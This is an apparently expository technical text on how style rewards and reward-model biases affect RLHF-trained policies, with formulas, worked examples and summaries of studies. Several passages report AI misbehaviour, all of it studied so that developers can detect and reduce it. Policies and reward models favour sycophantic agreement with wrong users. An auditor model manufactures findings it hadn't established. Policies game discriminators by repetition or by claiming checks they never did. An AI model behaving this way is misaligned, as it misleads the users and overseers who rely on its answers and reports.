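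After the repair for length bias, the AllenAI model's accuracy with long correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B's rose from 71% to 81.4%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected of a model that had been relying on length. The researchers also found and reduced a bias toward answers in a certain position in a list, but this repair changed almost nothing for Skywork-Llama-8B on multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the repairs and at least 69.3% after each of them.

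The strength of the correction, α, needs tuning. In one experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how strongly the reward model's highest-scoring label correlated with correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the preference for high confidence at α = 1 raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but α = 1.5 reduced it to zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, α = 1 cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the correction also removed the part of the model's response to the label that was justified.

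The problem is worst with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. The researchers took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a user who suggested a wrong answer. The five models scored the user's wrong answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction from the AllenAI model's hidden state lowered this rate from 50% to 36% on academic questions. But on questions the model had been getting wrong, it also lowered the rate at which the model favored a user's correct suggestion, from 83% to 37%. On mathematics, the model favored wrong suggestions more often than before. Agreement with users who are right and with users who are wrong lies along much the same direction in the hidden state, so one can't be removed without the other.

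The repair is also unlikely to work for a bias toward the style of particular language models. All five reward models tended to score text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct higher, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and most of them scored the style of one or more other models lower. Fein and colleagues argue that this preference is too entangled with content for one direction to capture. Their evidence is weaker here than for sycophancy, because removing a single direction left a simple detector of the style close to guessing in four of the five reward models. They didn't report how that removal would affect the reward. Either way, a developer who trains a style classifier on one model's answers as examples of good style should expect it to reward sounding like that model.

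Other repairs target several biases at once. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) suppress neurons whose activity tracks features such as length, changing less than 2% of neurons. Liu and colleagues prepare a separate correction to the final layer for each feature on a list, then apply the ones that matter most for a given dataset. On pairs where style and user preference conflict, this raised RM-Mistral-7B's agreement with users from 20% to 56%. The small Skywork model rose only from 23% to 40%, so it still scored the answer with the favored style higher in most of these pairs.

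Little evidence exists yet on how policies behave after training on repaired rewards. Fein and colleagues tested their repaired rewards only by using them to select the best of 64 answers. On school mathematics, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model. Liu and colleagues did train policies with GRPO, and a separate language model rated the results less wordy and less sycophantic, at about the same quality.

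The same arithmetic applies to any trained classifier with a linear final layer, although nobody in these studies repaired a style classifier. A developer could, for example, remove the hedging direction from a formality score. A prompted judge that runs on another company's servers doesn't expose its hidden state, so the developer has to rewrite its instructions instead. After either change, the developer has to rerun all the tests, not only the one that failed, because, as Fein and colleagues warn, fixing one bias can redirect the policy toward another.

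## Calculating how a style weight changes accuracy

A developer who knows what a style classifier rewards can estimate how a given weight will change accuracy. Rewarding a style makes the policy less accurate if its answers in that style are already right less often than its other answers to the same question. A short formula predicts the change from this difference in accuracy, exactly for an idealized learner and approximately for real training.

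### The best policy for a given weight

For a single prompt x, training tries to maximize

average of R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with R = r + w·s

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy and y stands for an answer. If the policy could take any probabilities at all, the best ones would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r + w·s)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the definition of KL divergence shows why no other policy does better, because the goal turns out to equal

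β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise.

The best policy therefore changes how often each of the reference policy's answers appears, but adds no new answers. If two answers are equally common under the reference policy and one has a combined reward 1 point higher, the best policy gives that answer 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1.

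The style score enters the formula as w·s/β, so the ratio w/β sets how strongly style affects the policy, and a published weight is hard to interpret without its β. Multiplying the whole reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They used β = 0.02 in one GRPO experiment. With that β, a style weight of 0.1 would eventually make an answer with s = 1 about 148 times as common as an equally good, initially equally common answer with s = 0.

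### The covariance rule

Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the average of a is the policy's accuracy, A. Differentiating the logarithm of π* with respect to w gives

d log π*(y|x) / dw = (s(y) − s̄) / β

where s̄ is the policy's average style score on that prompt. When w goes up slightly, answers with above-average style scores become more common, and the others become rarer. Multiplying both sides by a·π* and adding up over all answers gives the effect on accuracy:

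dA/dw = Cov(a, s) / β

The covariance is the average of a·s minus the product of the averages of a and s. It is positive if right answers tend to have higher style scores than wrong ones, and negative if they tend to have lower scores. The developer has to calculate it from the answers of the current policy, meaning the best policy at the present w. With many prompts, the developer calculates the covariance within each prompt and then averages across prompts.

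For one question, the covariance can also be written as

Cov(a, s) = A · (1 − A) · (average s of right answers − average s of wrong answers)

A developer can estimate this by sampling many answers to questions with known solutions, marking each answer right or wrong, and comparing the style scores of the two groups. The factor A·(1 − A) is largest when the policy is right half the time. It is zero when the policy is always right or always wrong, because there is then no mix of right and wrong answers to shift.

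The rule works for any off-target feature if that feature's score replaces *a*. If a policy's shorter answers also hedge less, a brevity reward will reduce hedging, which may partly explain why a length penalty made Lamparth and colleagues' model overconfident.

### Four answers to one hard question

Suppose a question invites a common mistake. Before training, the policy's answers are correct and confident 20% of the time, correct and hedged 30%, wrong and confident 30%, and wrong and hedged 20%. The main reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the style score is 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording, and β = 1. The formula for π* then gives these shares, in percent:

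| Answer | Before training | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 20.0 | 29.2 | 44.7 | 55.4 |
| Correct, hedged | 30.0 | 43.9 | 24.6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong, confident | 30.0 | 16.1 | 24.6 | 30.6 |
| Wrong, hedged | 20.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy | 50.0 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 66.7 |

With the main reward alone, training raises accuracy from 50% to 73.1%. Adding a style weight of w = 1 lowers that by 3.8 points, and w = 2 lowers it by 6.4. Confidently wrong answers nearly double between w = 0 and w = 2, and end up slightly more common than before training. If confident and hedged answers had been equally accurate, the style weight wouldn't have changed accuracy, but it would still have increased confident errors.

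The covariance rule predicts the first drop well. At w = 0, the average style score is 0.4 among right answers and 0.6 among wrong ones, so the slope is 0.731 × 0.269 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.039. At that slope, accuracy would fall by 3.9 points per unit of w, and it actually falls by 3.8 from w = 0 to w = 1. It falls by only 2.6 points from w = 1 to w = 2, because the slope flattens to −0.034 at w = 1 and −0.019 at w = 2.

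Accuracy levels off as w rises because the style reward doesn't change how accurate each kind of answer is. Confident answers are right 64.4% of the time at every weight in the table, and hedged answers 80.3%. Raising w only shifts the policy from hedged answers to confident ones, which go from 45% of the total at w = 0 to 86% at w = 2. Accuracy on this question therefore can't fall below 64.4%, however large w gets, whereas extending the initial slope in a straight line to w = 10 would give 34%.

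The example also shows why changing β differs from changing w. Halving β at w = 1 gives style the same pull as w = 2 did in the table, but it also doubles the pull of the main reward, so accuracy is 84.5% instead of 66.7%.

### How a helpful style reward becomes harmful

If the style score can only be 0 or 1, raising its weight always moves accuracy on a single question in the same direction, because each style's accuracy is fixed. If the score has more levels, raising the weight can first increase accuracy and then reduce it. Suppose a crispness classifier gives 0 to wordy answers, 1 to concise ones and 2 to clipped ones that leave out necessary conditions. With the main reward alone and β = 1, 60% of a policy's answers are wordy and right half the time, 38% are concise and right 80% of the time, and 2% are clipped and right 10% of the time.

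| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped answers (%) | 2.0 | 8.3 | 24.3 | 49.5 |
| Accuracy (%) | 60.6 | 64.1 | 59.0 | 44.2 |

The covariance is 0.053 at w = 0, close to zero at w = 1, and negative after that. At first the reward mostly replaces wordy answers with concise ones, which raises accuracy, but later it mostly replaces concise answers with clipped ones, which lowers it. A developer who measured the covariance only before adding the style reward would have predicted an accuracy of 77% at w = 3.

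The average slope over many questions can change sign even with a yes-or-no style score. Confident answers may be more accurate than other answers on easy questions but less accurate on hard ones. If the policy becomes fully confident on the easy questions first, only the hard ones still contribute to the slope, so it turns negative.

A link between style and accuracy in a fixed collection of texts is therefore weak evidence about a trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result about repairs to reward models. A repair may remove a bias, move it to another feature, or overcorrect and make the answers worse, and no score calculated on a fixed collection can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every text in it. This is because the policy will write different texts, and the collection doesn't determine how the repaired reward behaves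 on those. Developers can distinguish the outcomes by sampling from the trained policies and tracking several features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs and found none that reported this evidence.

### The same argument applied to sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* uses a covariance to explain why models agree with users' false beliefs more often after RLHF. It starts from the reference policy and turns up the whole reward, where the rule above turns up only w. The total change in any behavior g is then

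Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

with the covariance taken under the reference policy. (The paper's own β is the inverse of the one used here.) When the reward pulls only weakly, this is close to Cov(g, r)/β, and agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under a strong pull the average can mislead. The exponential grows so fast that a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the rest, and agreement may rise even though the average reward favors correcting the user.

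The researchers tested this on questions from factual benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. They added a user who suggested a wrong answer, or who objected to the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

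They then split the prompts by which kind of answer the reward favored and used best-of-n sampling to select answers from a different model. As n grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others, so the sign of the gap predicted the direction of the change. The test is less informative about the size of the change, because the 128 answers were generated under instructions to agree or to correct. A policy's natural answers would have a different mix of agreement and correction, and different rewards.

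The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops RLHF from increasing it. The penalty is β·log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the reference policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among its correcting ones. The researchers didn't train a policy with this penalty.

The formula can also set a penalty for confidently wrong answers, and the size of the penalty depends on the baseline. In the four-answer example, training with w = 1 lowers the share of confidently wrong answers from 30% to 24.6%, so the penalty is zero if the baseline is the policy before training. But training with w = 0 lowers the share further, to 16.1%. Using that policy as the baseline gives a penalty of 0.53, which keeps the share at 16.1% when w = 1.

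### Measurements from real training runs

Real training algorithms don't jump to the best policy, so it is worth asking whether covariances also describe what they do. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For a language model, it says that

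change in the average of a trait = Cov(ω, trait)

where ω is an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The covariance rule follows as a special case. If the policy is the best one for its weight and w rises by a small amount Δw, then ω is about 1 + (s − s̄)·Δw/β. The Price equation itself holds for any training algorithm, provided that each answer's trait score stays the same. But ω is only known once the update has happened, so the equation accounts for past changes and can't forecast the next one.

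In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a certain option, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and ran 100 updates with three random seeds for each setting. They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints.

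Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained with no hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up with almost no tendency to follow them. The sum of the estimated covariances differed from the measured change by less than 0.033, on a scale where following every wrong hint is close to 1.

A second experiment tracked 15 features inside a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters while GRPO trained it on school mathematics. The predicted and measured changes at each update had a correlation of 0.98. Features that went with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those that went with wrong answers generally became less active. These changes mostly stopped after three to five updates, while accuracy on the training problems kept improving. The covariance at the start of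 training therefore predicted the direction of a feature's change fairly well but its size poorly.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026) introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and change the ones that cause misaligned traits. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, developed the framework with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the team tested it across several RL pipelines and models.

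### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The covariance rule describes how much harm a style reward does, but not why style and truth diverge. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's widely used 2018 classification divides Goodhart failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose half the variation in a formality score reflects how careful the answer is and half is chance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only about 1 point above average in care, because selecting high scores also selects lucky ones. This usually makes the gain smaller than expected without turning it into a loss.

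In an extremal failure, a style correlates with accuracy in the ordinary range but not beyond it. This happened with the crispness classifier. Conciseness helped until the policy began giving clipped answers, which had been too rare to affect the original measurement.

Causal failure happens when training produces the sign of quality without its cause, as when a policy learns to write formally but not carefully. Soubki and colleagues compare this to a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of male widowbirds. These males mated more successfully, although the added feathers had not made them healthier.

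The idealized formula doesn't capture this failure. It assumes that training only changes how often the model gives each complete answer, so if formal answers are more accurate, giving more of them raises accuracy, whatever the reason they are more accurate. But a real network can learn formality separately from content and apply it to answers it would otherwise have worded casually, including wrong ones.

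Adversarial failure occurs when whatever is being assessed exploits the measure. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. When the auditor was rewarded for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying a planted behavior, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. A style reward for sounding careful can be exploited in the same way, since a policy can write "I checked this against two sources" without checking anything. Because reward hacking doesn't require intent, the line between causal and adversarial failure is blurry for trained models.

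### Over-optimization since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, contains the classic measurements of this decline. Human judgments were too expensive to collect throughout training, so the researchers used a large reward model's judgments instead. They trained smaller reward models on those judgments, then optimized policies against the smaller models. The policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose and then fell.

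"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" plots the large reward model's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With best-of-n sampling, the score followed the curve d·(a − b·d), which peaks at d = a/(2b). With reinforcement learning, it followed d·(a − b·log d). The constants a and b depended on the smaller reward model being optimized, and the large model's score degraded less when that smaller model was bigger.

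Later work has reduced over-optimization, for example by averaging several reward models, but Lambert's *Over Optimization* calls it unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model. It also affects methods like DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. PPO typically moves the policy much farther from the reference policy than best-of-n does, so a reward that looks safe under best-of-n may still fail in PPO training. A stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimization but can slow training.

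Lambert also describes a check that Anthropic used in 2022. The researchers split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from the first model no longer came with higher scores from the second. A developer can do the same with two style classifiers to detect when the policy is exploiting quirks of one, but this won't detect a bias that both learned from the same labelers.

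In the hint experiment, the model acquired a bad habit even though the reward checked arithmetic correctly and had no errors for the model to exploit.

### Where the formula fails

The covariance gives the slope of accuracy at one style weight, w, and that slope changes as the policy moves. For a larger change in w, a developer can give each sampled answer an extra weight of exp(Δw·s/β) and recalculate the accuracy. The result is exact for the ideal policy if the sample is large enough. But the result for a large change in w depends on rare answers, like the 2% that are clipped, and a sample of a few dozen may not contain any.

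Imperfect optimizers are harder to correct for. A training run usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so the formula tends to overstate the change when β is very small. GRPO can also make a small weight act like a large one, because its standard version divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and four of them are confident. At w = 0.01 the combined rewards are 0.01 and 0, but after the division the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as at w = 1. The small weight therefore doesn't weaken the training toward confidence on questions that the policy can't answer.

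The third failure is that habits carry over from one prompt to another. The formula treats each prompt separately, as if training the policy to sound confident about chemistry had no effect on how it sounds about history. But one network answers every prompt, and an update made for one changes its answers to others. In Soubki and colleagues' test questions, every hint was wrong, so a calculation on those questions alone would predict that rewarding correctness makes models follow hints less often. The models followed the hints anyway, because doing so had earned reward often enough on the training questions. A style reward given only on casual chat could affect medical answers in the same way.

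Nobody can yet predict such carry-over well. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest based on a research group's measurements. The group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on the others, which entrants then tried to predict. The best entries had rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.36 with the measured effects, depending on how the organizers counted blank predictions, against a possible maximum of about 0.85. These models learned from example answers, not from a reward, so the figures may not hold for RLHF. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that a style reward affects only the kinds of prompts used in training.

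## Ways to combine the style score with other rewards

A weighted sum gives a wrong answer the same bonus for style as a right one. Other formulas limit that bonus, make it depend on correctness, or stop it once the policy's answers have enough of the style. In the table, r, s and w mean the same as before, and m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a score.

| Rule | Combined reward | Protects against | Main weakness |
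|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | r + w·s | A policy that ignores style | Enough style makes up for a wrong answer |
| Sum on a common scale | (r − m_r)/σ_r + w·(s − m_s)/σ_s | One score dominating because its numbers are larger | Tiny differences count for a lot once most answers score alike |
| Yes/no style score | r + w if s ≥ t, otherwise r | Exaggerating the style | No guidance for answers far below t |
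| Capped score | r + w·min(s, c) | Exaggerating the style beyond c | Full bonus for wrong answers up to c |
| Multiplication | r·s | High reward for an answer that fails on either score | Rewards bad style when r is negative |
| Gate | r + w·s if the answer passes a check, otherwise r | Style bonuses for wrong answers | Errors in the check |
| Constraint | Highest average r for which average s ≥ θ | More style than the developer wants | A badly chosen target θ |

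### Sums and scales

A weighted sum can have many terms. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, for example, gives three factuality rewards a total weight of 1, multiplies a preference model's score by 0.1, and adds a length penalty and a format reward. A term's influence depends on both its weight and how much its score varies. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes training a model to turn music into computer programs, warns that the rewards with the most variance can dominate even if the developer didn't intend them to.

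The usual way to put the scores on a common scale is to subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation before adding them. The weight then sets how many standard deviations of main reward one standard deviation of style is worth. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes an early use of this method, in which one model scored rule-following and others scored human preference. Their scores had different ranges, so the researchers rescaled them using running means and standard deviations.

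Dividing the style score by its standard deviation can cause problems late in training. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.02 as almost every answer comes close to the maximum score. A gap of 0.02 between two answers then grows from a tenth of a standard deviation to a full one, so it has ten times the effect on the reward. Training keeps pushing the policy toward a style it has already learned. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) proposes adjusting each reward's weight according to how close the policy already is to that reward's maximum.

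### What GRPO does to a weight

GRPO itself divides by the standard deviation after adding the rewards, separately for each group of answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this discards information. Suppose a group has two answers, scored on two yes/no rewards, and one answer earns neither. The other answer's advantage is 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. With two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their total rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

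The problem is worse in larger groups when style and truth conflict. Suppose two of four answers are correct but plain (r = 1, s = 0) and two are wrong but stylish (r = 0, s = 1). At w = 0.99, the totals are 1 and 0.99. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. At w = 1.01, the signs flip, and training favors the wrong answers just as strongly. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that when two rewards move in opposite directions, the totals are almost equal, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the small difference between them.

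GDPO, proposed by Liu, Dong and colleagues, rescales each reward separately within the group. It then multiplies each by its weight, adds the results, and rescales the total across the whole batch of prompts. In the example with four answers, the advantages before the batch step are only ±0.01 because the two rewards are so evenly matched. GDPO also helps when every answer in a group is wrong. In that case, GRPO turned a style weight of 0.01 into a full-strength push toward confidence, whereas GDPO keeps the advantage at 0.01 until the batch step. But GDPO still magnifies trivial differences in style. If a group's style scores are all 0.50 or 0.51, it treats that gap like one between 0 and 1.

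In five training runs on using software tools, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When trained using GRPO without the division, the model never produced the correct format. But *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* reports results without the division for every method it compares, because the division added its own distortion. Since these results differ, developers should try both versions.

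Rescaling each reward separately doesn't make the effect of the weights predictable either. Liu and colleagues trained a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, but lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. Brevity is much easier to learn than correctness. In a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. A developer who halves a style weight may therefore see no change, which doesn't show that the style reward is harmless. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes the more basic objection that GDPO still weights the rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

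### Yes/no and capped style scores

A classifier's confidence that a text is formal can keep rising after the text is formal enough, so rewarding confidence directly gives the policy an incentive to exaggerate. A yes/no score removes this incentive by giving the same score to every answer that passes a threshold t. It also removes some noise, since small changes in confidence don't matter unless they cross t. But if none of the policy's answers reach t, they all get the same style score, and the policy can't learn from it how to improve its style.

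Combining several yes/no rewards makes this more likely. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward equal to the minimum of three yes/no scores, for format, length and diversity. An answer earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. Passing the diversity test therefore can't make up for a broken format, but an answer that fails one test earns the same 0 as an answer that fails all three.

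A cap keeps the style score gradual up to a chosen point and constant above it. It would have prevented the damage done by the previous section's crispness classifier, which gave concise answers 1 point and clipped ones 2. With the score capped at 1, clipped answers score no higher on style than concise ones, and accuracy at w = 3 is 74.7% instead of 44.2%. The developer has to know where the useful range ends, since a cap at 2 would change nothing.

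Neither rule checks whether an answer is true, so even a capped score can reward a wrong answer. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of reward hacking in legal reasoning, uses a reward based on counts of citations, legal terms and words. It measures each count in standard deviations from the original model's average and limits the result to between −3 and 3. With weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer can earn up to 6 points without being correct or even containing a complete sentence.

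### Five formulas for two styles

How much the form of the style score matters is clear from an older experiment by de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a model with no previous preference training, to continue short prompts in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. A separate discriminator scored each style, and PPO trained the policy on the sum. The reward had no term for content or truth. The researchers compared five ways of computing each style's contribution:

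- **Probability:** the discriminator's probability that the text has the target style.
- **Calibrated probability:** the same, after an adjustment to make the discriminator's confidence match its accuracy.
- **Logit:** the discriminator's raw score, which has no fixed upper limit.
- **Yes/no:** +1 if the probability is at least 50%, and −1 otherwise.
- **Dynamic weight:** a weight for each style that depends on the gradient of its discriminator's loss, so that a style the text still lacks usually counts for more.

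They tested each model on 2,000 prompts and used the same discriminators to count how often its output had both target styles. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Reward | Negative and informal (%) | Perplexity | Negative and formal (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.1 | – | 7.0 | – |
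| Probability | 38.5 | 76.6 | 10.85 | 25.9 |
| Calibrated probability | 19.04 | 73.5 | 13.25 | 26.3 |
| Logit | 52.65 | 98.9 | 16.35 | 62.5 |
| Yes/no | 56.8 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| Dynamic weight | 60.25 | 31.5 | 37.5 | 35.0 |

Adding up probabilities barely improved on the untrained model. The likely reason is that a policy can earn a good total by perfecting whichever style is easier. With a yes/no score, perfecting a style that already passes earns nothing, and the only way to gain is to add the missing one. This simple rule did about as well as dynamic weighting. (The printed formula for dynamic weighting has its signs the wrong way round, and would reward text for missing the target. The results suggest that the code had them right.)

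In this experiment, De Langis and colleagues calibrated the discriminators, not the policy. They used temperature scaling, which divides a discriminator's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence realistic. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.133 to 0.016 for sentiment and from 0.267 to 0.111 for formality. They describe the effect on the policy as a modest improvement, which is true of each style alone, but the share of texts that were both negative and informal fell by half. Calibrating a classifier evidently doesn't guarantee a good reward, and it doesn't teach the policy to express realistic confidence.

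Training on the raw scores led to reward hacking. When the KL penalty was too weak, the models often became highly repetitive. Some texts meant to be negative and informal repeated "I don't know", which the discriminators scored highly. A developer who measured caution by counting hedges would have mistaken this repetition for caution. The researchers chose settings that avoided it, even if the reward was lower.

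De Langis and colleagues also noticed that factual claims changed. Given "Dwight is a city in", the original model continued with Illinois, and the four models trained for different styles continued with Illinois, Michigan, Iowa and Iowa. The original model described Alan Thomas as an Australian footballer, and the others described him as a British composer, a Scottish footballer, an English footballer or a British actor. Nothing in the reward favored keeping the facts the same. But the researchers didn't measure how many claims were true, or how often the original model contradicts itself when given the same prompt twice. Their examples are a good reason to test accuracy after style training, but they can't show how much accuracy fell.

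### Multiplying by a style factor

Multiplying the style score by the other reward, r, prevents an answer from getting a high reward on style alone. If both scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with r = 0 gets no reward however polished it is, and a very good answer gets little if its style is terrible.

With an ordinary reward model, though, the score r can be negative, and multiplying by the style score s then rewards worse style. If a poor answer has r = −2, a style score of 0.9 gives −1.8 and a style score of 0.1 gives −0.2, so the worse style gets the higher reward. Adding a constant to make every r positive avoids this, but the constant can change which answer training favors. Suppose one answer has r = 2 and s = 0.5, and another has r = 1 and s = 0.9. The products are 1.0 and 0.9, so the first answer wins. After adding 5 to both values of r, the products are 3.5 and 5.4, so the second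 wins. The choice of constant is arbitrary because only the gaps between a reward model's scores have meaning. Multiplication is best kept for main rewards with a real zero, such as the share of tests passed.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) use multiplication in a less risky way, with a style factor that rewards closeness to human writing rather than more of some quality. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to continue stories. The main reward came from a language model that graded each continuation against criteria chosen to favor expert human writing over the model's own. Training on that reward alone raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human average was 17.

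They therefore multiplied the main reward by a factor that code computes from 12 features. These include the number of paragraphs, the average length of sentences and how much it varies, the variety of vocabulary, the rates of several punctuation marks, and the share of dialogue. For each feature:

1. Measure its value in the new text and in the human continuation of the same story.
2. Divide the gap by the standard deviation of the feature among human texts.
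3. Give a score of 1 if the result is at most 1. Beyond that, lower the score in a straight line until it reaches a fixed minimum at 4 standard deviations.

The factor is the average of the 12 scores. A value can be too high or too low, so a model can't keep raising the factor by adding semicolons or shortening sentences. The table shows some of the results, with punctuation counted per 100 words and the main reward scaled so that human writing scores 10.

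| | Human | Before training | Main reward only | With the style factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Semicolons | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Style factor | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Main reward | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The factor corrected the worst distortions without lowering the main reward. However, the factor itself rose only from 0.61 to 0.71, and dash use stayed well below the human rate. This is partly because the factor is an average, so the worst possible score on one feature can lower it by at most one twelfth. The experiment was small and involved fiction, so it doesn't show how such a factor would affect factual accuracy. The method also needs a human text for each training prompt.

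Li and colleagues apply a stricter multiplier to length when they grade writing. A text gets full credit at 88% to 115% of the target length, and the credit falls to zero over the next 20%. They introduced length targets after finding that models otherwise wrote sections of papers up to three times as long as the human originals, and that the longer sections tended to get higher grades.

### Rewarding style only in correct answers

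A gate adds the style bonus only if the answer passes a check:

R = r + w·s if the answer passes, and R = r if it fails

If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the same as multiplying r by 1 + w·s. The table applies a gate to the earlier four-answer example, in which confident answers were wrong more often than hedged ones. It also shows what happens if the checker always passes a particular 20% of the wrong answers in each group, confident and hedged. Those answers earn the main reward as well as any style bonus.

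| Checker | Reward | Accuracy (%) | Confidently wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Main reward only | 73.1 | 16.1 |
| Perfect | Weighted sum, w = 2 | 66.7 | 30.6 |
| Perfect | Gate, w = 2 | 90.6 | 5.6 |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers | Main reward only | 66.9 | 19.8 |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers | Weighted sum, w = 2 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| Passes 20% of wrong answers | Gate, w = 2 | 73.8 | 22.1 |

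With a perfect checker, the gate turns a style reward that lowers accuracy into one that raises it to 90.6%. Part of this gain comes from a larger total reward for being correct, not from style. A correct, confident answer now earns 3 points instead of 1, while wrong answers still earn nothing. Raising the main reward for a correct answer from 1 to 2.27, with no style reward, would also give 90.6% accuracy and 5.6% confident errors. For a fair test, a developer should therefore compare the gate against both the original main reward and a larger one.

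A weighted sum with the larger main reward still does worse than the gate. With 2.27 points for correctness and w = 2, accuracy is 87.7%, and 11.3% of answers are confidently wrong. The gate produces fewer confidently wrong answers because it doesn't make wrong answers more confident.

The faulty checker cuts the gate's accuracy from 90.6% to 73.8%. Confident errors rise to 22.1%, more than with the same checker and no style reward. The damage is large because the checker always passes the same wrong answers, so the policy can learn to give them. If it instead passed each wrong answer at random 20% of the time, accuracy would be 85.9%. A developer therefore needs to know which kinds of wrong answers a checker repeatedly passes, as well as its overall error rate.

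The calculation also makes the gate look better than it is, because it assumes that training can change the frequency of each complete answer separately. A real policy often has to choose its tone without being able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being right whatever tone it uses. With w = 2, sounding confident earns an average bonus of 0.2, and hedging earns none. The gate never penalizes confidence, so it can still teach the policy to sound sure of its guesses. Rewards for calibrated confidence avoid this by penalizing confident errors.

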